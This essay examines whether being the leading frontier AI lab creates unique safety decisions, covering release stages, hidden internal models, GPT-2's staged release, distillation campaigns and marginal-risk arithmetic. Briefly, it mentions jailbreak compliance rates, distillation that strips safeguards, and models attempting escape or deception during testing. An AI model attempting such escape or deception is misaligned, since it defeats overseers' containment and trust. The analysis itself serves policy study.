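# Does leading the frontier change which safety decisions an AI lab faces?

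## The claim, and what it means for a lab to lead

A frontier AI lab is a company or research group that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the frontier, the highest level of capability any developer has reached. The frontier moves quickly, so a model that was there a year ago may now be less capable than several cheaper ones. Three of the best-known frontier labs are American: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind them.

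Every AI lab makes safety decisions, such as which tests to run on a new model, what protections to build around it, and who may use it and when. Some people inside and outside the labs believe that the lab with the most capable model faces decisions no other lab ever faces, such as whether to release an ability nobody else has. They conclude that a careful lab makes the world safer simply by leading. This conclusion gives a safety-minded company a reason to compete as hard as it can. If the conclusion is false, the company has to justify its speed on other grounds.

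### From training to release

A lab trains a model by running a large neural network over text and other data, on thousands of specialised chips, and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Anthropic's strategy essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists data, computing power and better algorithms as the main ingredients of progress.

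A trained model then goes through some or all of these stages:

- Internal deployment. The lab's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. This can start long before the public hears of the model, and it need not lead to a release. Anthropic wrote in its risk report of February 2026 that a new model usually goes through several days or weeks of growing internal use before staff treat it as a default.
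- Restricted release. Selected outsiders get access, often so that defenders can use a dangerous ability before attackers have it. Anthropic took this route in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability.
- General release. Any customer can use the model, but the weights stay on servers under the lab's control. The lab can therefore filter requests, look for misuse and withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended its public model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government applied export controls to it, according to *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.
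- Open-weight release. The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall them afterwards, and users can remove the safeguards, a danger that Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, raises about Chinese models in particular.

Labs tie these stages to tests through capability thresholds. In its safety framework, a lab sets in advance the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The framework that followed, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make and use weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19. In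 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had not reached this threshold. It still placed Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, under its ASL-3 safeguards, which aim to withstand persistent misuse attempts and protect the weights from most thieves. They do not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically.

These commitments leave room for judgement. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a later edition of the company's report, Zvi Mowshowitz expects labs to rewrite or work around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. Mowshowitz also expects labs to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it is plainly risky but technically falls short.

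In its basic form, a threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how many other models can do the same. The fifth lab to reach a given capability level faces the same kind of threshold in its own framework as the first lab did. So thresholds alone give no reason to think that a leading lab's decisions differ from other labs'.

### Three premises

The claim that a careful lab should lead for safety's sake comes apart into three premises:

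1. Some safety decisions arise only for the lab that reaches a capability first.
2. How that lab decides changes the risk to the whole world, beyond the risk from its own product.
3. A lead in the hands of a careful lab therefore has safety value of its own, apart from anything else the lead brings.

Suppose a lab finds that its new model can break into widely used software and that no other model can. Releasing it would help attackers. Withholding it would deprive defenders of the best tool for finding the same vulnerabilities and cost the lab revenue. A release dilemma is a choice like this, in which releasing and withholding both carry serious expected harm or loss. A lab that reaches the same ability a year later, when three rivals already sell models with it, faces a different choice, because attackers can get the ability elsewhere. Premise 1 is that some choices disappear or change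 once another lab has gone first.

Anthropic's *2028* gives a version of this example with countries instead of companies. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese lab had built a model at the level of Mythos Preview before an American lab did, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software vulnerabilities and chains them together on its own. The party could then have used the system against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. In this example, the order in which labs reach a capability determines who gets to choose how to use it, and that choice affects people far from the lab.

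Premise 2 can fail even where premise 1 holds. A lab may face a choice unique to it, choose well, and change very little because a rival arrives three months later and chooses differently. *After Mythos*, from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), praises Anthropic's restraint over Mythos Preview but warns policymakers not to assume that the precedent will hold once other developers reach comparable thresholds. In published notes on the essay *Core views*, the researcher Andy Matuschak raised the same problem, objecting that Anthropic had not explained how its actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would pay attention to its safety work.

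Even if both of those premises are true, concluding that a careful lead is valuable requires two further assumptions. The first is that the careful lab would make better decisions than whichever lab would otherwise have been first. The second is that winning and keeping the lead would not reduce safety by more than those better decisions improve it. Matuschak's notes are relevant to the first assumption because they describe the strong incentives that founders, funders and employees all have to accelerate. Matuschak wanted a reason to believe that Anthropic would resist those incentives.

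Much of the case against leading comes from Anthropic itself. In its February 2026 risk report, the company listed ways in which building powerful models may help other developers build them sooner. Rivals can train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation), and they can learn from Claude, or from leaks, which methods are worth trying. Commercial success also draws investment into the whole industry and raises demand for chips, which increases their supply. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its finding that risks were low. It also thought that faster progress might reduce some risks, for instance by preserving the lead of democracies over authoritarian states, and it did not claim to know whether the overall effect was to raise or lower risk. Mowshowitz adds an effect that Anthropic did not list, which is that people push harder when they are behind, and he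 thinks the effect on OpenAI looks large.

Many supporters of the claim value a lead because it gives a lab time. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5* describes a leading story of how AI turns out well, in which a safety-focused lab gets a real lead, then uses it to slow down and do safety work as it approaches automating AI research. The post, which its author labels as quick and low-confidence, welcomes Anthropic's position in mid-2026 for this reason. It also concedes that, even on an optimistic view, the lead may be only months.

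Opponents of this view favour the fast follower, a lab that deliberately stays a few months behind the leader and matches what the leader has shown to be possible. They argue that such a lab can still study near-frontier models and speak with authority on policy without pushing the frontier forward.

### Being near the front and being first

Labs have several reasons to want to be at or near the frontier, and most of them have little to do with being first. A simple way to sort them is to ask what a lab would lose by being second, three months behind.

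The main argument of *Core views* was about research access. Anthropic wrote that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how any method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will also have to come from large models. Renting access to someone else's system isn't enough, because work such as interpretability (reading a model's internal computations) requires a lab to have the model itself. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly reported that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

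All of this supports having large, recent models, but very little of it supports having the single best one. In 2023, Anthropic said it feared that excessive caution would leave careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". A lab three months behind the leader is not in that position, unless a dangerous property has appeared only in the newest model.

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that working with some of the world's most capable and widely used models also gives it credibility with policymakers that it would not otherwise have, or deserve. It hoped to make safety practices cheap enough that other developers would copy them and legislators would see them as practical. The report defines staying on the frontier as developing systems that are "among the world's most capable", so several companies can be on the frontier at once. The company added that it would not preserve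 its position "at all costs", though it would regard losing that position as losing an opportunity that is hard to replicate.

Revenue is more sensitive to rank, because some customers will pay only for the best model, and revenue funds the chips that the next model needs. But revenue supports a safety argument only if the lab then uses its money or position to make the world safer, and in that case the argument depends on one of the other reasons. Premise 3 differs from all of these because the value it describes comes from being the one who decides, so a lab that slips to second place loses all of it.

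In their founding statements, the labs mostly argue for being near the front. In its Charter, published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI wrote under the heading "Technical leadership" that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI was arguing about how to have influence, and did not say whether it had to be ahead of everyone else.

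A different passage of the Charter comes closer to premise 3. OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise makes sense only if it matters who leads at the end, and it implies that a careful rival's lead would be as good as OpenAI's own. Few later statements go as far. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), set out five principles for the company, which include neither the demand to be on the cutting edge nor the promise to stop competing. He wrote instead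 about releasing models step by step so that society can adapt, and about periods when OpenAI may need to work with governments and other AGI projects before going further.

Anthropic's position has moved towards framing the issue as a contest between careful and careless developers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls Anthropic's existence a "calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Much of this argument depends on powerful AI coming regardless, which is only partly true if a lab's own efforts make it arrive sooner. The plural "labs" again implies that being at the frontier means belonging to a leading group.

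Anthropic's conduct in 2022 shows how much a research lead can differ from a public lead. The company trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. *Core views* explains that Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had shrunk. Its lead over public models therefore affected the decision, as premise 1 would predict. But being careful meant giving up the chance to lead in public. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023.

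### Four kinds of lead

A lead is the number of months that a lab's nearest rival would need to match the lab's best model. But people use the word for at least four different things, and a lab can have one of them without the others.

A lab leads in internal models if it has the strongest system anywhere, whether or not outsiders can use it. This kind of lead is the hardest to observe, and it matters most to decisions about internal deployment and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

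A lab leads in public models when its best released system is better than everyone else's. Customers, journalists and independent testers measure this kind of lead. The best released system also determines much of what an ordinary attacker can do, because an attacker who cannot steal weights has to use released models. A lab can lose its public lead on purpose by delaying a release, while its internal lead stays the same or grows.

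A lab may lead in one domain, such as hacking or biology, without leading overall. Safety decisions often depend on this narrower kind of lead, since thresholds refer to particular dangerous abilities and not to average scores. A lab that ranks third overall could still be the first to face a difficult decision about whether to release a model that can, for example, help design pathogens.

In political argument, a lead most often means one country's lead over another. In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and called such estimates uncertain. The paper's better-known figure of 12 to 24 months is a goal, which Anthropic argued the United States and its allies might reach by 2028 if they closed loopholes in export controls on chips and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. Anthropic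 cited one estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Part of Anthropic's case for this national lead is premise 3 on a larger scale. Anthropic argued that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The paper also gives evidence that the trailing side is less careful. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In US government tests using a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

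Those figures support the view that it matters which developers lead, but they do not show that a longer lead makes the leaders more cautious. The paper bases that claim on incentives, which also operate inside the United States. If close competition between an American and a Chinese lab discourages testing, close competition between Anthropic and OpenAI should too, and a two-year national lead would not reduce it. A country's lead can give its labs time for caution only if they do not use that time to race one another. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limits on its Chinese competitors.

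### Model 2: a lead that outsiders could not see

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model stronger than any it sold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's systems as of 15 July, including two unreleased models called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had made available outside the company, and Model 2 was somewhat more capable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

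How far Model 2 was ahead of Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Mowshowitz notes that it scored only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general capability index, about one month of progress at the usual pace. On a test where models have to find the root causes of real failures from Anthropic's past research, Model 2 solved 62.8% of the problems and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz thinks Model 2 was several releases ahead for the company's internal purposes but only slightly ahead in general. If so, Model 2 gave Anthropic a larger lead in AI research than the general index suggests.

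Mowshowitz called Model 2 probably the best model in the world, but no outsider could be sure, because nobody outside OpenAI could test it against OpenAI's unreleased systems. Rankings of public models could not have shown whether it led, and the August report described the situation a month earlier. According to Axios, Anthropic itself was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability.

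Model 2 was not an isolated case. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public* (2026), used a chart from the testing organisation METR to compare Anthropic's best internal model with its best public one, day by day, from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points on the same capability index, or a little over three months at Mowshowitz's rate of 1.5 points a month. This conversion is rough, but if leads between labs are only a few months long, a hidden gap of three months is enough to reverse the order, so the lab that appears to be second may be first.

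This affects Premise 1, because a lab cannot treat a decision as the leader's alone unless it knows, or believes, that it leads. If it wrongly believes that it leads, it may hold back a model to deny attackers an ability that a rival is about to sell. If it wrongly believes that it trails, it may release a model on the assumption that others already have the same ability, and so become the first to spread it. Rivals can also speed up to close a gap that they wrongly believe exists.

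Some writers want to shrink the hidden gap by law. Brinton proposed that labs use only publicly released models for internal research. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that no lab use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. This would amend an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days but no release requirement. Either rule would bring the internal and public leads much closer together and give outsiders a better idea of which lab was ahead. But labs may have good reason to hide some models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their unreleased models were too dangerous to release.

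## Decisions that fall to the first lab, to later labs and to all of them

Premise 1 depends on what happens to a decision when a second lab reaches the same ability. Some decisions disappear because the first lab has settled them for everyone. Others recur in much the same form, so the leader only faced them earlier. In the remaining cases, every lab faces the same question, but the stakes depend on what rivals already have.

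Decisions that disappear support premise 1 most clearly, and decisions whose stakes change support it in part. Decisions that only come earlier give it little support, because a careful lab in second place will face them too, a few months later and with more information. Eleven decisions are classified below.

| Decision | Who faces it | How position matters |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing that an ability exists | The first lab to disclose it | Exclusive |
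| Releasing with no record of incidents | The first lab to release it widely | Exclusive |
| Judging a threshold nobody has judged | Every lab that gets there | Earlier for the leader |
| Giving defenders a head start | Labs with an ability that attackers cannot yet get | Exclusive while that lasts |
| Releasing a model that rivals can learn from | Any lab ahead of some rival | Higher stakes for the leader |
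| Matching the leader's safeguards | Later labs | Exclusive to later labs |
| Undercutting a restricted release | Later labs | Exclusive to later labs |
| Publishing the weights of a closed ability | Any lab that has the ability | Highest stakes for the first to publish |
| Securing weights | Every lab | Higher stakes while few labs have the ability |
| Containing models in testing | Every lab | Earlier for the leader |
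| Internal deployment | Every lab | Same question, different stakes |

### GPT-2: how long a first choice lasted

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that could continue almost any passage in fluent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not publish the full model because people could use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI released a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withheld the training data, training code and full weights.

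OpenAI did not expect to keep the ability to itself for long. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the model, but it hoped that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right.

The company then released GPT-2 in stages, with a version of about 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August, and the full model in November. Selected partners studied the larger versions before the public had them. Other groups' progress was already affecting the decision by May, when OpenAI justified that month's release partly by saying that many groups could now train something similar.

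By August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version more than five times as large. Yet nobody had published a full-size model, and some groups were holding back on purpose. The developer Hugging Face adopted a staged approach like OpenAI's, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that had built a similar model called Grover. The startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that matched the size of models already public.

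Two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models ended this restraint by publishing the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 before OpenAI released its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported training the copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, mostly by adapting Grover's code. They argued that OpenAI's delay made sense only if the model was hard to replicate, and they had found it fairly easy. They also argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so defenders needed them.

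Connor Leahy built a copy alone and planned to publish it, but decided against it after a public debate. The copy turned out to be weak. In a note titled *Addendum*, Leahy still worried that somebody could use it as a shortcut to a stronger model, and thought that releasing it would undermine the case for caution.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* mentions some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual instances. It also cites researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, who found that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat. Its evidence came mostly from the smaller versions, since it published the report the same day as the full model. The evidence also doesn't show whether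 the staged release prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

By then, releasing the full model made little difference. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. Other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI released the full model anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

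Five years later Jack Clark, who had helped write the original announcement and had since moved to Anthropic, looked back on the episode in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark still thought that well-founded forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but that people have a poor record of judging when, at what scale and how severely. By then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

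OpenAI was the only group with the ability for less than six months, but its choice determined what the public could download for six to nine months. The extra months depended on other groups choosing to hold back, and one group that disagreed was enough to end them.

Later breakthroughs spread at a similar speed. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs followed with similar models. These are prominent examples, not a representative sample. GPT-2 was also very cheap to copy by today's standards. Far fewer organisations can afford to match a current frontier model, but those that can are the leader's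 main rivals.

### Decisions that the first lab makes alone

News that an ability exists can come out only once, and it helps rivals even if the lab that reveals it publishes no weights or methods. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough makes others realise that they can do it too and put far more effort into it. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it withheld the model but confirmed that a simple method worked at a larger scale, and it described the method in its paper.

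A lab also chooses how and when to reveal an ability. In its 2023 report on the risks of GPT-4, OpenAI discussed "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would speed up its competitors. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. Expert forecasters it consulted predicted that delaying the launch another six months and publicizing it less than GPT-3 would reduce the risk. Nobody could check these predictions by running the alternative launch.

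The decision to reveal an ability falls to whichever lab discloses it first, which may not be the lab that reached it first. If the leader says nothing, a second lab that reaches the ability independently faces the same choice. The leader cannot count on keeping the secret for long, because researchers gossip and change employers. Secrecy also prevents defenders and governments from preparing for the ability. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for discussing GPT-2 publicly.

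Only the first lab to release the ability widely does so with no record of incidents. In August 2019 Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, "you have to generate [your own] evidence". A lab can do that through a staged release, watching how people use a weaker version before it decides about a stronger one.

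Later labs start with this record of which kinds of misuse people tried, how often, and which safeguards failed. The record is less useful if their models have different strengths or attract different users, and it will contain little if the first lab gave access only to a few trusted organisations. Even so, the second lab has an easier decision than the first, which had to decide without such a record.

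Every lab has to judge, under its own safety framework, whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. The first lab to approach a threshold faces this decision earlier and with less help, because it must invent tests and decide what counts as crossing. Anthropic had this problem in August 2026, when its most concrete tests had stopped registering gains. Other labs should run into it as their own models improve. They may be able to use Anthropic's solution, if it finds and publishes one, but they will still have to apply it to models Anthropic has never seen.

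A lab can give defenders a head start only with an ability that attackers cannot get elsewhere. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models such a head start as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond. The lab commits to a schedule that sets how capable each side's model is at each moment. A defender and an attacker then compete over software vulnerabilities, using the models the schedule gives them.

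In this game the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities. Raising both sides' capabilities equally may not help, because the defender can get stuck in a race where each improvement only cancels out the attacker's. Giving the defender the model first creates a gap in the defender's favor. The lab's best schedule balances the value of that gap against the loss from delaying the general release. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the order in which people get access deserves attention, whereas existing safety frameworks cover only whether to deploy or withhold a model.

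In their game, one lab controls access. With two labs, the head start lasts only until either one sells the ability to everyone, so the second lab can extend it by restricting its own model or end it by releasing that model to everyone. Anthropic could create a head start alone by restricting the release of Mythos Preview, but it could not maintain it alone. Premise 1 therefore holds for creating the head start, but much less for how long it lasts.

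### Distillation and other ways a release helps rivals

Any lab that releases a model lets its competitors study and use it. American labs worry most about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI object when rivals distill theirs without permission.

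*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports how much Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, gained from training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it solved under 1% before extra training, about 3% after training on questions and final answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on worked solutions. The gains were much smaller on MATH, a harder set, where the model scored 11% after training on answers alone and between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions. On the easier problems, nearly all the benefit came from seeing the reasoning, which is a good reason for a lab to hide it.

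Real distillation campaigns are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The labs mostly targeted Claude's coding, reasoning and use of software tools. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so at least this rival began to benefit from the release almost at once.

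The practice extends beyond these three labs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

It is less clear how much all this shortens a lead. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, responded to Anthropic's accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, and he did not think distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' abilities.

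One reason is that the best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a lab cannot copy them from a rival and has to pay for its own computing. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, also argues that distilled data mostly provides a starting point and that the large gains come from later reinforcement learning.

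Epoch AI guessed that distillation might let a lab get close to frontier abilities with several times less computing power. It doubted that this saving would offset the roughly tenfold disadvantage in computing power that many Chinese labs face, and it called the evidence patchy. Distilled models also tend to do better on popular benchmarks than in general use, so a rival can look closer to the frontier than it is. Distillation probably shortens a lead without erasing it.

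Rivals can also learn by reconstructing a method from public hints, hiring people who know it, or using a released model in their own research, for instance to write code and run experiments. In principle, a follower could use the leader's newest model to build a better one without paying to develop every model in between. This would matter more if AI systems came to do most AI research. In that case, the leader could keep its best model for internal use or sell only limited access to it.

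A lab has commercial reasons to do the same. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a market in which a small firm distils a large firm's model, saves on data and undercuts its price. The large firm can sometimes choose a strategy that drives the copier out of the market. It can also threaten to distil its own model into a cheaper one, which makes copying less attractive. So when a leader withholds a model to keep rivals from learning from it, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is protecting the public or its profits. Lambert doubted that any leading lab would stop selling access to other developers, which it would have to do to make distillation really difficult.

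Any lab that outperforms a rival at some task faces this decision, not only the leader, because the rival could use its outputs for training. Lambert thought Claude's outputs were especially valuable for training other models in early 2026 because no other model matched its skill at long, multi-step tasks, and he expected this advantage to fade within months. In maths, rivals already had plenty of models whose outputs they could use. A release therefore helps rivals most when the model can do something no other available model can, whatever the lab's overall rank.

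Leading labs also learn from the labs behind them. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open-weight models. Large labs also read the papers that smaller ones publish.

### Decisions that only later labs face

Only a later lab has to decide whether to match the leader's safeguards. In 2019 several groups chose to follow OpenAI, though not always enthusiastically. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's intentions were admirable but questioned whether all the fanfare was warranted.

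A rival that copies a model's abilities does not automatically copy its safeguards. Anthropic argued that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's protections, so a later lab that adds none of its own may end up with a dangerous ability and no safeguards. White House official Michael Kratsios similarly wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Both accounts come from parties that want to restrict the practice, but the technical point is plausible because a lab that collects millions of coding answers has little reason to collect refusals as well.

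A later lab can undermine the leader's restricted release by selling the same ability to everyone, and the customers the leader turned away give it a commercial reason to do so. The students at Brown had no commercial motive and undermined OpenAI's restriction because they thought wider access would help defenders. A later lab may also argue that its release adds little risk because others already have the ability, which is known as a marginal risk argument.

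Both leaders and followers can face the decision whether to publish the weights of a model with an ability that labs have so far kept closed. The best open-weight models usually come from labs behind the frontier, but a leader can publish too, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-2, after the Brown team had published a model of the same size. The stakes are highest for the first lab to publish, because nobody can recall the weights, and every other lab's filters and access checks then protect much less.

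One open release can also encourage others. According to Epoch AI, several Chinese labs began publishing weights after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and the Chinese company Baidu cited DeepSeek when it dropped its commitment to closed models.

This weakens the case for leading. A lab months behind the frontier can still be the first to sell an ability to everyone, or the first to release it to the public permanently. These decisions may affect the world more than the leader's original choice to hold back, and a careful lab cannot make them for its rivals by staying ahead.

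### Decisions that every lab faces

Every lab that trains a dangerous model has to protect its weights from thieves, but the harm from a theft depends on how many others already have the same ability and how well they guard it. While only one lab has the ability, that lab's security determines whether anyone else can steal it. Once several labs have it, a thief can pick the one with the weakest defences, so good security at the leading lab is no longer enough to contain it. After somebody publishes comparable weights, an attacker gains much less by stealing a closed model.

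Labs also have to contain models during testing, for example by running hacking tests on computers that cannot reach real systems. The danger comes mainly from the model's own abilities and behaviour, so it remains even if a competitor has a similar model. The leader may be the first to see a new kind of escape attempt or deception. Later labs can prepare if the leader publishes what happened, but otherwise each may have to discover the problem for itself.

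Every lab that deploys its models internally has to decide how much access to give them and how closely to monitor their work. Lambert notes that frontier labs keep some models for internal use only and train other models on their outputs. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that these labs can also run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up their own research. It thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A leader can use its internal model to extend its lead, while a lab in second place can use one to catch up. The leader's caution with its own model does not reduce the risk from a second lab that monitors its model badly.

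## How other labs' models change the risk of a release

Premise 2 is that the first lab's decision changes the risk to the whole world. How much it does so depends on what people could already do without that lab's model. The marginal risk of a release is the difference it makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it,

where both terms assume that every other available model and tool stays as it is. The same model can have a high marginal risk in January and a low one in June, although nobody has changed it.

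The idea entered the AI debate through open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed counting only the misuse that such models make possible beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises their method in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk, and examines existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk the release adds, judges how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

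Kapoor and colleagues found weak evidence of marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. They thought studies had reached conflicting conclusions partly because each had covered different steps. Such findings age quickly. In 2024, one of their examples of low marginal risk was the automated search for software vulnerabilities, and two years later Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in that field.

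### An invented example

Suppose two labs, A and B, each have a model that can help with a serious attack. The chance of an incident in a given year is 1% if neither model is public, 3% if one is, and 3.3% if both are. All figures in this example are invented.

If A releases first, its model adds 2 percentage points to the risk. When B follows, its model adds only 0.3, because most attackers who want the ability already have it. B's model still adds some risk, even if its safeguards are better, because attackers stopped by A's safeguards can try it. For example, if A's safeguards block 90% of attempts, B's block 95%, and the two fail independently, an attacker who tries both models succeeds 14.5% of the time, compared with 10% for A's model alone.

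A's release adds 2 points only until B releases. If B will release three months after A whatever A does, A's release adds 2 points for a quarter of the year and 0.3 for the rest, or about 0.7 points averaged over the year. With a one-month lead, it adds about 0.4. The leader's decision therefore matters more than the follower's, but with a short lead the difference is small. This calculation leaves out any effect of A's release on B's timing. If A's release helps B finish sooner, through distillation for instance, A is also responsible for some of the risk from B's earlier release.

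The risk from other labs' models can also fall, because a lab can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did when it suspended Claude Fable 5. If A withdrew its model, B's unchanged model would add 2 points instead of 0.3. A lab that chose weaker safeguards because a rival's model was available would then have to reconsider them. Open weights do not create this problem, because nobody can withdraw them.

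### When both labs release in the same week

Now suppose that A and B release in the same week, each knowing the other's plans. Each can correctly say that its own model adds only 0.3 percentage points of risk, because the other's model will be public anyway. But together the two releases raise the yearly risk from 1% to 3.3%.

| Case | A's own addition | B's own addition | Rise in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
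| Only A releases | 2 points | none | 2 points |
| B releases long after A | 2 points | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Both release in the same week | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

In the last case the labs' own figures add up to 0.6 points, and neither lab accounts for the other 1.7.

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed harms of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one case, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither person makes a difference, since the victim would have died from the other's bullet. Parfit thought it absurd that neither had done wrong. In his view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. To identify who is responsible, Parfit looked for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

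In the same-week case, preventing the first 2 points would have required both A and B to hold back, so neither lab can use the other's release as an excuse. If the shares need to add up to the total, averaging what each lab adds over both possible orders of release gives each lab 1.15 points. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this method in 1953.

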